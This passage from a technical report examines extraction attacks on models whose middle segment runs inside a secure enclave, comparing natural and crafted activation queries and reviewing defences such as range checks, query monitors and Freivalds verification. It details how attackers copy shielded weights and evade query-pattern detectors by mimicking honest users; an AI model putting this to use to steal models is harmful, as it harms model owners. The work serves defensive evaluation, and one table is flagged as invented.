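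An attacker who knows the segment's layout can give the copy the same number of neurons, but training may still not produce a close match. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that student networks often disagreed with the teachers they were trained to copy, even when both had the same architecture. They suggest this may happen because many different students can match the teacher on the training inputs but disagree with it on new ones. They expect a sufficiently comprehensive set of training inputs to prevent this, which gives an attacker a reason to send more varied activations, whether natural or crafted.

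The choice of probes also depends on whether the attacker wants task accuracy or fidelity, meaning agreement with the original model. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no statistically significant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its task performance. A type of probe that improves accuracy may therefore not improve fidelity.

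### Neurons that only unnatural activations switch on

To explain how a network works internally, interpretability researchers often overwrite an activation and measure how the output changes. Although they aren't trying to clone the network, their measurements are a guide to the outputs an attacker would get from crafted activations.

Many of these experiments produce unnatural activations by accident. A common method copies some entries of one natural activation into another. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but copying the second entry of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that the same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.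 All three popular methods they tested on real networks moved activations measurably away from the natural distribution.

Some of these changes have no effect. If the next operation multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding any vector v in the null-space of W (any v with Wv = 0) leaves the result the same. A probe that differs from a natural activation only in this way helps with an exact copy but probably doesn't help with one that only has to work on natural inputs.

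Other changes switch on neurons that natural inputs leave off. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a layer receives four natural activations: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) from class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) from class B. One of its three ReLU neurons computes z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄, which equals 0, 0, −1 and −2, so its output is zero for all four. One way to turn a B into an A is to add the difference between the two class averages to (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The neuron now outputs 0.5, and this alone changes the network's decision to A.

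A copy trained only on natural activations can leave this neuron out. If many crafted probes switch on neurons like this one, a small copy trained on those probes may lose accuracy on natural activations because it must also fit behaviour that users never see.

The attacker may not notice such a neuron if the enclave returns only a label. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a second signal from the context. The altered activation gets the label A as long as the second signal is below 0.75, so nothing looks unusual. When the signal is 0.8, the label becomes C, which no natural activation would have produced with that signal. An attacker who could read the layer's output tensor would have seen the unexpected 0.5 immediately.

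### Plateaus around natural activations

Small changes to an activation often have little effect on a language model's output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations that two prompts produce after the first layer and moved from one to the other in small steps, running the remaining layers each time. One prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", and the other replaced the last word with "in". The output changed abruptly about halfway and hardly changed before or after that. They call the regions where the output hardly changes stable regions.

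Untrained models don't have these stable regions. In the models studied, which had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the boundaries between regions sharpened during training and were sharper in larger models. The regions also appear to be far larger than the linear regions that weight-recovery attacks exploit. The path from one activation to the other typically crossed a single boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates switched sign. A trained copy might therefore work well on ordinary inputs without reproducing most of those switches, as long as its boundaries between stable regions are in the right places.

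In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured how far an activation can move before it leaves its plateau. They rotated the activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and recorded the angle at which the activation near the end of the model had changed by a set amount. They found plateaus in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. One was Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their results.

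How much a model responds to a push on its activations depends strongly on the push's direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built some directions from pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The model responded more to a push along these directions than to an equally large push in a random direction. It also responded slightly more to either of two concepts alone than to a mixture of both. By their fitted curve, an even mixture of two equally sensitive concepts needs a push about 6% larger to have the same effect. Single directions differed much more from each other, with the most sensitive changing the predicted probabilities up to about 70 times as much as the least sensitive. This is similar to the 50-fold spread that Quemy found at GPT-2's final layer.

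Small random changes to natural activations are therefore likely to be a poor use of queries. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 1/64 with any particular sensitive direction, so most of the change is in directions the segment barely responds to. The attacker gets back almost the same tensor as before. An exact copy has to reproduce this insensitivity, but the attacker would usually learn more about how the segment treats real inputs by querying another natural activation.

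A large push changes the output, but it may move the activation to a region that no real input reaches, such as the one where the neuron in the earlier example switches on. A point between two natural activations may be a better choice, because the output changes fastest at the boundary between them. An attacker can find such points without knowing any sensitive directions, although natural inputs may also rarely fall exactly on the boundary.

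These measurements probably exaggerate the problem for a short segment. Both groups changed an activation in an early layer and measured the result near the end of the model, and plateaus become more pronounced as that distance grows, so a shielded segment of two or three layers may have only faint ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can't tell why plateaus exist. The plateaus may be a way of correcting errors, a general robustness that models acquire in training, or a mechanism that returns slightly unnatural activations to the natural manifold. In each case, small random probes would return little new information.

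### Copies trained on synthetic images

Distillation researchers have tried unnatural inputs mainly because owners often keep a model's training data private. In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) copied the same image classifiers using up to 50,000 images from various sources. These were real photographs from the original training set or unrelated ones, abstract patterns drawn by small graphics programs, pictures of randomly overlapping shapes (called Leaves), or pure noise. The table gives the accuracy of one kind of student (the copy) on real test images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consist of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

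| Images used to train the copy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training images | 95.98% | 78.35% | 67.14% |
| Program-drawn patterns | 94.02% | 73.27% | 56.89% |
| Overlapping shapes | 92.08% | 66.02% | 28.03% |
| Noise | 69.24% | 22.09% | 5.37% |

On the easiest task, the patterns are nearly as good as real photographs, but this result takes about 20 million queries. The program randomly distorts and blends the images during training, so the teacher has to process 50,000 new versions in each of the 400 passes. Frank and Davis also trained CIFAR-10 students without distortion or blending, which takes at most 50,000 queries because the attacker can store and reuse the replies. The copy then reached 87.33% with the original images and only 31.84% with the patterns. Natural inputs therefore have a much larger advantage when queries are scarce.

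Natural images don't always work, however. When Frank and Davis used photographs of aircraft to copy the CIFAR-10 classifier, the student scored 11.39%, barely better than guessing and much worse than with noise. The teacher had put nearly all the aircraft into a few classes, so its outputs contained almost no information about the others. The best training sets made the teacher predict every class about equally often. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) had reported the same pattern with noise, where selecting images to balance the teacher's predictions raised accuracy from 81.62% to 92.88% on handwritten digits, but only from 2.09% to 5.40% on CIFAR-100.

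Crafting can also make a poor set of images more useful for training. When Frank and Davis altered the aircraft photographs to lie near the boundaries between the teacher's classes, the student's accuracy rose from 11.39% to 88.14%. Altering the original CIFAR-10 images in the same way barely changed the student's accuracy, which went from 95.98% to 95.94%. Crafted inputs were therefore most useful when the natural ones covered the teacher's behaviour poorly. An attacker on a split device could often improve that coverage by choosing a better mix of real inputs.

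The more recent *IDeaL* (Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus, 2026) makes synthetic images much more efficient. It starts from the same kind of overlapping shapes and adjusts every pixel until different parts of an image, and different images, produce dissimilar features inside the teachers. Students trained on 1,000 of these images matched or beat students trained on 1,000 real photographs, which is the clearest sign that a small number of well-designed inputs can do as much as natural ones. With a million images of each kind, the real ones were better. The adjustment also requires gradients from inside the teachers, which an enclave doesn't provide.

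An attacker could use gradients from a partly trained copy instead. Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022) do this in *IDEAL* (a different method despite the name) to design images without querying the teacher. They introduced it because earlier methods did badly with few queries. With 250,000 queries and no real data, a method that used the teacher's class probabilities reached 51.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and one that used only its labels reached 32.18%. Ordinary distillation, which didn't have these restrictions, reached 94.34% with the training images.

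Agreement with the original on synthetic inputs can be a misleading guide to how well a copy works on real ones. In *Smoothing the Black-Box*, Jiménez and Pujol (2026) copied small classifiers of tabular data using only evenly spread synthetic points. They compared ordinary copies with copies that learned the distance to the boundary between classes, which tends to smooth that boundary. For the largest neural networks, the smoother copies made 16.6% fewer errors on real test data but disagreed with the original 6.0% more often on evenly spread points. An attacker who picked the copy that agreed more with the original on synthetic points would therefore have chosen the one that made more errors on real data.

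### Mixing natural and perturbed inputs

An attacker can query with perturbed activations as well as natural ones, but under a query limit, each perturbed query takes the place of a natural one. With 100,000 queries, an attacker who uses 30,000 on perturbed activations has 70,000 left for natural ones, so the perturbed ones are worth including only if they improve the copy more than another 30,000 natural ones would.

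In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) made nearly this comparison with language models. A language model converts each token of text into a list of numbers before its first layer. The researchers altered these lists by adding noise, blending two documents, or blending each pair of neighbouring tokens into one position. The student learned to match the teacher first on altered text, then on ordinary text. The standard run used ordinary text throughout and the same number of teacher predictions.

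All three methods produced a better student. Blending neighbouring tokens worked best, reducing the loss on ordinary text by 0.025 nats for a 135-million-parameter student and 0.020 nats for a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Replacing ordinary training with distillation had improved the smaller student by only 0.017 nats. The larger student's average accuracy on seven tests rose from 52.5% to 53.5%. The extra text that blending normally lets in doesn't explain the gain, because the smaller student still improved by 0.028 nats in a run that packed the same text as the standard run into half as many positions during the altered stage. That stage lasted for 30% of training, so the run needed about 15% fewer teacher predictions.

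The benefit depends on the size of the change. For the larger student, noise of size 0.5 gave less than half the benefit of noise of size 0.75, because the teacher's predictions hardly changed. At size 1.2, the predictions became so bad that the student ended up worse than with ordinary text alone. The best size for the smaller student was 0.4, which Cai and colleagues could find only by trying several values. Too much altered text also did harm. When 70% of training used blended text, the smaller student did worse than one trained without a teacher. An attacker would need extra queries, or at least extra training runs, to find a good setting.

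The benefit doesn't seem to come from learning how the teacher behaves on unnatural inputs. In one test, the student saw only ordinary text but was trained to match the teacher's predictions for noisy versions of it, and it still got about 90% of the benefit. Cai and colleagues also measured how each model's predictions changed after a small step in the direction of the noise. The student's changes were almost unrelated to the teacher's (correlation at most about 0.03), whether or not the student had trained on noise. The researchers suggest that noise stops the student from fitting unstable details of the teacher's predictions.

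If this explanation is right, perturbed probes would help an attacker who wants accuracy more than one who wants fidelity, since fidelity requires copying the unstable details too. The experiment measured only how well the students predicted text, not how often they agreed with their teachers. The students were also much smaller than the teachers, and an attacker whose copy is as large as the segment may have less need to ignore details.

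The comparison also changes if an attacker can store the teacher's replies. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues trained on the same 262 million tokens 16 times, and noise improved the student by about 0.02 nats. An attacker using only ordinary text could record the teacher's 262 million predictions once and reuse them. But each new noisy input needs a new prediction, so adding noise in the first half of training would require about 2.1 billion more. The noisy run would therefore need roughly nine times as many queries to reduce perplexity by about 2%.

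Results on blending images conflict. Frank and Davis's student models did better when training included blended images. With the original CIFAR-10 images and no other distortion, blending raised accuracy from 87.33% to 95.00%. According to *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), earlier experiments had found that blended inputs make the teacher's predictions less useful because the blends lie outside its training distribution. These findings can both be true if the effect depends on how far the blends are from real images and how many real images the student has. When Frank and Davis combined blending with extreme distortions, accuracy fell from 95.98% to 94.04%.

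A teacher can also behave very differently on unnatural inputs than on natural ones. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) used teachers deliberately trained to give wrong answers outside their intended domain. In one test, a student trained only on intended images scored 80.4% on them and 58.1% on similar photographs from another source. With training on both kinds, the score on intended images fell 3.8 points to 76.6%, and the score on the other photographs fell to 10.5% because the student learned the teacher's wrong answers. In a second test, where the unintended images were pictures of digits, the score on the intended task fell by only 0.4 points. Ordinary teachers are not trained to give wrong answers, so these losses are closer to a worst case than to what an attacker should expect.

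Networks with batch normalisation store averages of their internal activations during training and use them afterwards. *The Knowledge Within* (2019) explains that random inputs can produce very different averages from real ones, even if the inputs have the right mean and variance. A copy that adapts to random inputs then fails on real data. An attacker could avoid this by computing the copy's stored averages from natural activations only.

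### Experiments on hidden blocks

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of copies of the same segment trained on natural, crafted and mixed hidden-layer activations with the same number of queries. *Neighbourhood Distillation* (Shao, Moroz and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest experiment, which split image classifiers into blocks and trained a replacement for each block separately. The aim was to make distillation faster, and the researchers had full access to the original networks.

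For most of their tests, they ran real images through the earlier layers and trained each replacement to match its block's output on the resulting natural activations. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with 269,000 parameters, full-size replacements preserved the original accuracy of 91.6%. Smaller replacements reduced accuracy to 88.2% when the whole network had 136,000 parameters and to 83.5% when it had 105,000. Further training of these two assembled networks recovered most of the loss, raising accuracy to 91.0% and 90.0%. Natural activations alone were therefore enough to make good copies of hidden blocks.

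Shao and colleagues also added random noise to the outputs of the original blocks and found that accuracy barely changed until the noise passed a threshold. A copy can therefore make small errors everywhere with little effect on the task, which weakens the case for using crafted probes to remove them.

In a separate test, they trained the blocks only on Gaussian noise. They report that this works better for shallow blocks than for deep networks, because a shallow block computes a simpler function. This suggests that noise would work better on a short shielded segment than the poor results with noise images on whole classifiers imply. But they didn't limit the number of queries, so we can't tell from this test whether noise or natural activations would need fewer.

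Work on compressing language models gives some idea of how much the choice of natural activations matters. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) removes several layers from a model and replaces them with a single operation, fitted using activations from 32 passages of 2,048 tokens. Switching from one general collection of text to another changed average accuracy by at most 1.09 points. Specialised tasks are more sensitive to the choice of text. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) deletes some of the weights in a model's blocks and then repairs the blocks. It reports that repairing them with computer code instead of general web text raised the score on a programming test by 60%. An attacker who wants a copy for one purpose may therefore gain more by choosing suitable real inputs than by crafting activations.

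Two features of a split device also make crafted activations less useful than the distillation results suggest. First, whoever controls the device can collect as many natural activations as the query limit allows by running ordinary photographs or text through the open layers, which will later supply the copy's inputs. Researchers who train students on synthetic images usually do so because they have no real ones. Second, a copy of a single shielded segment receives exactly the activations that the real segment would, because it sits behind the original open layers. When Shao and colleagues replaced many blocks in a row, each replacement received slightly wrong activations from the one before, and training on perturbed activations might have helped it tolerate those errors.

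## How should the advantage of crafted activations be measured?

A company that plans to ship a shielded segment can measure the advantage itself by trying to copy a segment of a model it owns. Because it knows the real weights, it can check every copy against the original. The author examined no published evaluations of attacks on enclave-partitioned models for this reference. The design below is the author's own and borrows from evaluations of attacks on ordinary prediction services.

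### Four sources of queries

The defender copies the same segment several times and changes only the tensors it sends. Every arm of the experiment gets the same kind of reply and has the same limit, say 100,000 queries. The four arms send:

- natural activations, recorded while the open layers process real inputs
- natural activations with added noise, or blends of two natural activations
- crafted tensors whose entries are all zero or positive
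- crafted tensors with any values.

Comparing the last two arms shows how much negative entries help. If the enclave begins with a ReLU, negative entries can't help, so the defender can drop the last arm.

Testing only natural activations understates what an attacker with boundary observation can do, because that attacker may also feed noise or other unusual but permitted inputs into the open layers. A defender who wants to estimate N_obs should add an arm for these inputs. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) make a similar distinction between direct queries, which set a model's inputs, and indirect ones, which pass through a conversion step first. They copied models on Amazon's service through such a step, and the copies matched the originals on every input they tested. The service helped by letting them leave some features blank,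 which set the converted values to zero. Indirect access can therefore be nearly as good as direct access if the conversion step is easy to control.

The copying method can also distort the comparison. Weight recovery needs small steps that a list of recorded activations doesn't include, but a copy can be trained on any tensors. If the defender recovers weights in the unrestricted arm and trains copies in the others, the result mixes the effect of access with the effect of the method. The defender should therefore try both methods wherever they can work and keep the better result. Each result is still only an upper limit on what the best attacker would need, so the ratio between two arms estimates N_obs/N_free and could be wrong in either direction.

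Queries used in preparation also count. If an attacker tries five noise levels before choosing one, the queries for all five should be included. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, recommend also counting the examples that an attacker sends to the original just to check the copy.

### Counting queries to a fixed target

The defender could give each arm 10,000 queries and compare the fidelity of the copies, or choose a level of fidelity and count the queries each arm needs to reach it. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a guide to comparing optimisation algorithms, argue for the fixed target because its results are easy to interpret, such as one method needing three times as many queries as another. A difference in scores at a fixed budget doesn't show how many more queries the weaker method would need to catch up.

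*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) illustrates the problem with experiments on image classifiers. One copy agreed with the original on 88.5% of test images after 5,000 queries. Doubling the queries to 10,000 raised agreement to 91.0%, but a further gain of about the same size, to 93.4%, took 45,000 queries, or 4.5 times as many.

To find the count for each arm, the defender can draw one long list of tensors, train copies on the first 1,000 replies, the first 2,000, the first 4,000 and so on, and note where the copy first reaches the target. Some runs will never reach it. Leaving them out would favour an arm that succeeds rarely but quickly. Hansen and colleagues instead imagine an attacker who restarts after every failure. If a fraction p of runs succeed, the expected cost is

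T_s + ((1 − p)/p) · T_f,

where T_s is the average number of queries in a successful run and T_f the average in a failed one. Suppose eight of ten runs succeed after 20,000 queries on average and the other two stop at 100,000. The expected cost is 20,000 + 0.25 × 100,000 = 45,000. This is too pessimistic if a run failed only because training went badly, since the attacker can store the replies and train again without sending any more queries.

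The fidelity target also has to be attainable. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of clothing pictures ten times, using the same replies but different random starting weights and training orders. Fidelity was 93.4% on test images and only 60.2% on random noise. Even with the same starting weights and training order as the original, it rose only to 93.7% and 65.7%, because graphics processors don't add numbers in a fixed order. With a target of 99%, every arm that relied on training would have failed, so the comparison could not have shown which activations were more useful.

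### Separate test sets

The defender needs at least two test sets, one natural and one off-distribution. The natural set contains activations from real inputs that no arm has used. On this set, the defender can run the copy between the open layers and count how often the final prediction agrees with the original's. The off-distribution set contains tensors that no real input produces. On this set, the defender compares the copy's output tensors directly with the original segment's, because very different tensors might still lead to the same final label. The defender should fix the off-distribution set in advance and avoid building it with any one arm's generator, because that would give that arm an unfair advantage.

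Tramèr and colleagues reported agreement on real test data separately from agreement on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space. For a small neural network trained on census records, the copy agreed with the original as follows:

| Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement on evenly drawn inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
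| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The smallest query count in the table that reaches the 98% target is 1,112 when the copy is tested on test data and 4,450 when it is tested on evenly drawn inputs. The gap can also go the other way. A copy of a decision tree for detecting spam agreed with the original on 100.00% of evenly drawn inputs but only 87.20% of real emails, so a defender who tested only on random tensors would have thought the copy was perfect.

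Attackers may misjudge their own copies for the same reason. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained a copy on computer-generated images and checked it on other images from the same generator. It agreed with the original network on 97.5% of those images, but on 74.0% of real test images. When the attacker instead used photographs that were harder to classify than the original images, the check underestimated the copy, which scored 83.5% on the attacker's images and 91.8% on the real test. The defender should therefore use its own test sets to decide whether a run has reached the target, and separately record when an attacker would have stopped.

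### Repeated runs

Two runs of the same arm will give different counts. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a language-model project that first compared training recipes using one run each, then repeated one recipe with different random seeds to see how much the results varied. The variance between training runs was about twice the variance from using a limited number of test questions, so an error bar calculated from the test questions alone would have been too small.

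A defender should therefore repeat every arm of the experiment with new query tensors as well as new starting weights. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the choice of data, the starting weights and the training settings all noticeably affect results. Varying more of these at once brought a low-compute estimate closer to the ideal one, which took 51 times as much computation. If natural activations take 8,000 to 15,000 queries across ten runs and perturbed ones take 7,000 to 14,000, the experiment hasn't shown that perturbation helps.

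### What else changes the query count

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and argue that two attacks are comparable only if the attackers start with the same knowledge. When they sorted the papers by what the attacker knew about the data, the architecture and the outputs, the largest group had at most 11 papers. If the attacker's knowledge differs in these ways between the arms of an experiment, the difference could easily hide or exaggerate the advantage of crafted activations.

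A public model that resembles the secret one can save more queries than any choice of tensors. *Attackers Can Do Better* includes two copies of the same classifier. The one trained from scratch reached 79.9% fidelity with 10,000 queries, while the one that started from a network already trained on a large public image collection reached 81.3% with 1,000. The networks also had different architectures, so the public training may not explain the whole gap. If a company made its segment by lightly adjusting a public model, an attacker who starts from that model may need very few queries with natural activations. Crafted activations would then seem useless, even though they might still help against a segment trained from scratch. The defender should run the experiment with and without the public starting point.

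Knowing the architecture matters more for recovering weights than for training a copy. In the same experiments, a smaller network trained on 1,000 replies copied a 34-layer classifier with 82.5% fidelity, compared with 78.7% for a network with the classifier's own architecture. With 45,000 replies, the two were almost equal. Each arm should therefore be free to choose the size of its copy.

Some of the accuracy that an evaluation attributes to queries can also come from data the attacker already has. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) compared attackers who held different shares of a classifier's training images. Extra queries from other sources improved accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the images, and by at most 1.4% for one with half of them. Copies trained on the original's answers did about as well as copies trained on the true labels.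 On a split device, an attacker with labelled examples can put an untrained block between the open layers and train it without querying the enclave. The defender should measure the accuracy of this zero-query copy first, because only improvements beyond it come from the enclave's replies.

Unlabelled data also improves a copy. Jagielski and colleagues' copy of a small-image classifier reached 88.0% accuracy with 250 queries when it could also learn from images it hadn't sent to the classifier, compared with 86.5% with 4,000 queries when it couldn't. An arm that sends crafted tensors should have the same pool of natural activations to learn from as the natural arm, or the comparison will measure the effect of the extra data.

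Shafran and colleagues also devised a test of whether the replies to unusual inputs help an attacker. They altered the original model to return plausible but false answers whenever its confidence was low. Attackers who relied on unusual images then usually did little better than attackers who hadn't sent them, and sometimes did worse. A defender can similarly replace the replies to crafted tensors with those of an unrelated block. If the copy still works just as well on natural activations, any improvement from the crafted tensors didn't come from the true replies. Perturbed inputs may fail this test if, as Cai and colleagues suggest, they mainly stop the copy from fitting unstable details.

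An accurate model is easier to copy with high fidelity. In one experiment by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, the copy agreed with the original on 98.4% of the images that the original classified correctly, but on only 21.1% of those that the original misclassified. A defender who compares segments from two different models should therefore report agreement on correct and incorrect predictions separately.

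Every arm should use the real enclave's number format because rounding strongly affects weight recovery. Even with 64-bit outputs, Jagielski and colleagues got about one slope in 10,000 wrong. One wrong weight also distorts the neuron's bias, which affects many outputs. One recovered network with 128 hidden neurons agreed with the original on only 80% of test images. Keeping the recovered first-layer weights and training the remaining parameters raised this to 99.75%, so a defender who measured agreement before this retraining would have underestimated the attack.

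A query count has to be judged against the size of the segment. Jagielski and colleagues used about 140,000 queries to copy an image classifier with 193 million parameters, or one query for every 1,400 parameters. The best of these copies had the right answer among its top five guesses for about 86% of images, compared with 97% for the original. A similar number of queries recovered a network with 12,500 parameters almost exactly, at about 12 queries per parameter. Moving the cut changes both the function to copy and the natural activations that reach it, so the defender should test the cut it plans to use. To measure the effect of position, it should keep the number of shielded layers fixed.

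The defender should run separate experiments for an enclave that returns its output tensor and one that returns only the final predicted label. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries when a service returned only labels. Labels also hide the slopes that weight recovery uses, so returning only labels may hinder an attacker who uses crafted tensors more than one who trains a clone on natural ones.

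### An invented result

The table below contains invented figures for a segment with 64 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 64 outputs. It gives the median number of queries needed to reach three targets: bringing the assembled network within one percentage point of its original accuracy, matching the original network's predictions on 95% of natural inputs, and recovering the segment precisely enough to match its outputs on 99% of off-distribution tensors.

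| Queries sent (invented data) | Task accuracy | Natural fidelity | Near-exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3,000 | 9,000 | Not reached by 100,000 |
| Perturbed natural | 4,000 | 12,000 | 80,000 |
| Nonnegative crafted | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Unrestricted crafted | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |

The crafted arms have the same count in every column because they recover weights. The copy is of little use until they have recovered the last neuron, after which it works everywhere.

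The measured advantage of crafted activations depends on whether the attacker wants an exact copy or a working product. For an exact copy, crafted activations reduce the number of queries by more than three quarters, from over 100,000 to 24,000. For a working product, they take eight times as many queries, because natural activations reach the accuracy target after only 3,000. Averaging the two comparisons wouldn't help, because the result wouldn't describe either goal.

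The second headline also misdescribes the attacker's position. Someone who can write to the boundary can also send natural activations, so they need 3,000 queries for task accuracy, and crafting gives them no advantage for that goal. For near-exact recovery, they would choose unrestricted tensors and need 24,000 queries. A defender who looked only at the 24,000 figure and capped each device at 20,000 queries would prevent near-exact recovery but would not stop an attacker who only wanted a working product.

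## What can the enclave do about crafted activations?

A designer can restrict which tensors the enclave accepts, limit how many it processes, reduce the information in each reply, or change the weights to make them harder to recover. Most of these measures protect only against exact recovery. An attacker who only wants a working product can send natural activations, which any usable check has to accept.

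### Sign and range checks

If the open layers end in a ReLU, the enclave can reject every tensor with a negative entry. It can also reject tensors with entries larger than real inputs produce. Each check takes one comparison per entry, which adds negligible computation.

If a neuron turns on only for entries above the limit, these checks prevent an attacker from switching it on, but a copy can then leave it out. Within the limits, an attacker can still vary each entry separately, so copying an affine block takes as many queries as it would without the checks. The limits do rule out long steps, which makes rounding errors a bigger problem for the attacker.

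Tight limits also affect honest users. Suppose a designer sets each entry's limit to the largest value in a million recorded activations. A new natural activation then has about a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding any given limit, but with 4,096 entries, up to about 0.4% of honest inputs would exceed at least one. The designer can add a margin to each limit, or have the enclave reduce values over the limit to the limit instead of refusing the whole tensor.

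### Checks for unnatural combinations

Suppose natural activations have two entries between 0 and 10 that never differ by more than 1. The tensor (9, 1) passes the range check, but a check that looks at both entries together can reject it. For longer tensors, a designer can fit a bell-shaped distribution to recorded activations and reject anything too far from its centre. The enclave must then store how each pair of entries varies together. For 4,096 entries, that takes about 8.4 million numbers, which at 16 bits each would fill the 16 mebibytes that Mo and colleagues give as the limit on a phone. Storing only the main directions of variation takes much less memory but makes the check coarser.

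This check will sometimes refuse honest users. If the enclave refuses 1% of natural activations, someone who uses the model 100 times a day gets about one refusal a day. The true rate is probably higher than in the designer's tests. *D-ADD* (2025) criticises the usual tests of such detectors because they give honest users inputs from the model's own training distribution, which real users rarely have. A warehouse camera, for example, may see only three of a model's hundred classes, all in poor light. Honest behaviour also changes over time. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied a million messages from real chatbot users. Thresholds set on the early weeks for a 1% false alarm rate gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks.

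Checking each tensor separately also misses the small steps used in weight recovery, because an attacker can take them around a natural activation. The enclave has to keep a record of earlier queries to detect these steps. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a batch of queries with a stored sample of benign queries. An attacker can make a batch look more ordinary by adding natural inputs, but each one uses up a query. Nearly identical queries don't prove an attack, because a camera pointed at an empty corridor also produces them.

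Khilar argues that a monitor can catch only attackers who stand out more than the most unusual honest users. Suppose honest users behave exactly like the attackers in a fraction π of weeks, and the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks. The monitor can catch the attack in at most α/π of weeks. If α is 1% and π is 5%, that is at most one week in five. In Khilar's experiments, honest groups who ran a set of maths questions through the model triggered the detector in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as real copying campaigns did.

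Crafted activations should be easier to detect than chat messages, because many of them are activations the open layers can't produce from any input. But Khilar's monitor works by comparing accounts, and an enclave on one device handles only one customer's queries. An attacker who sends natural activations would also evade detection. *MISLEADER* (2025) notes that most existing defences assume attackers send out-of-distribution queries, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns that detectors based on query patterns may fail against attackers who imitate honest users.

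### Verifying the earlier layers

The enclave can ask for the network's input x and check that the open layers turn x into z, instead of judging whether z looks natural. If the enclave recomputed those layers, the split would save no computation. Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom system uses Freivalds' algorithm, a check that takes much less computation.

Suppose an open layer multiplies its input, a row vector, by a matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). For the input (1, 1), the correct result is (4, 6). The enclave has already picked a secret random vector s = (2, 5) and computed Ws = (12, 26). When the device returns (4, 6), the enclave takes the dot product of that result with s, which is 4·2 + 6·5 = 38, and of the input with Ws, which is 12 + 26 = 38. If the device had returned (5, 6), the first number would have been 40, and the enclave would have stopped.

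For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this check takes 8,192 multiplications, while computing the layer takes about 16.8 million. The enclave computes the ReLUs and other nonlinear steps itself, but these made up about 1.5% of the work in VGG16. Someone who doesn't know s can get a false result accepted only by luck. Tramèr and Boneh ran the check twice per layer, which puts the chance of fooling the enclave in a 50-layer network below 1 in 22 billion.

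Verification still takes noticeable memory and time. For VGG16, it reduced the enclave's memory use from 550 MB to 36 MB, which is still too much for many phones. A segment near the start of the network would need less, because the enclave only has to check the layers before it. Throughput was 6 to 20 times as high as with the whole network inside the enclave, but still well below that of an unprotected graphics processor. Attention layers would take more work to verify because they multiply activations by each other, so the enclave can't prepare Ws in advance.

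The check also works best with integers. Floating-point results can differ slightly between processors, so the enclave would have to accept small discrepancies, and an attacker could make small changes to z within that tolerance. Tramèr and Boneh avoided this by rounding inputs and weights to integers, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%.

Some faster checks are insecure. Soter and TSQP mix test inputs with known answers into the real data they send to the graphics processor, and they build all the test inputs from a small, fixed set of secret vectors. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that a device's owner can use this to tell the tests from the real data, and then tamper with only the real data. Making fresh test inputs each time would solve the problem, but the enclave would have to compute each answer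 with a full matrix multiplication. Slalom can safely reuse its secret vector because the vector never leaves the enclave.

Verification stops the attacker from choosing the boundary activation z directly, but the attacker can still observe it. The attacker also still chooses x and can submit noise instead of a photograph, so the enclave should check that x is a permitted input, such as an image with pixel values from 0 to 255. Exact recovery then becomes harder because the attacker has to control z through the open layers, but nobody has measured how many more queries this takes on a shielded segment.

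Encrypting z can't also prevent boundary observation if all the layers before the enclave are open, because the owner can compute z from x. It can help if some of the earlier layers are secret. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) presents a system of this kind called TEESlice, which keeps a public network outside the enclave and connects its layers through small secret blocks inside. The enclave adds a random mask to each activation before sending it out, then subtracts the mask's effect from the result. It can also use Freivalds' algorithm to detect tampering. This leaves the owner with input-only access.

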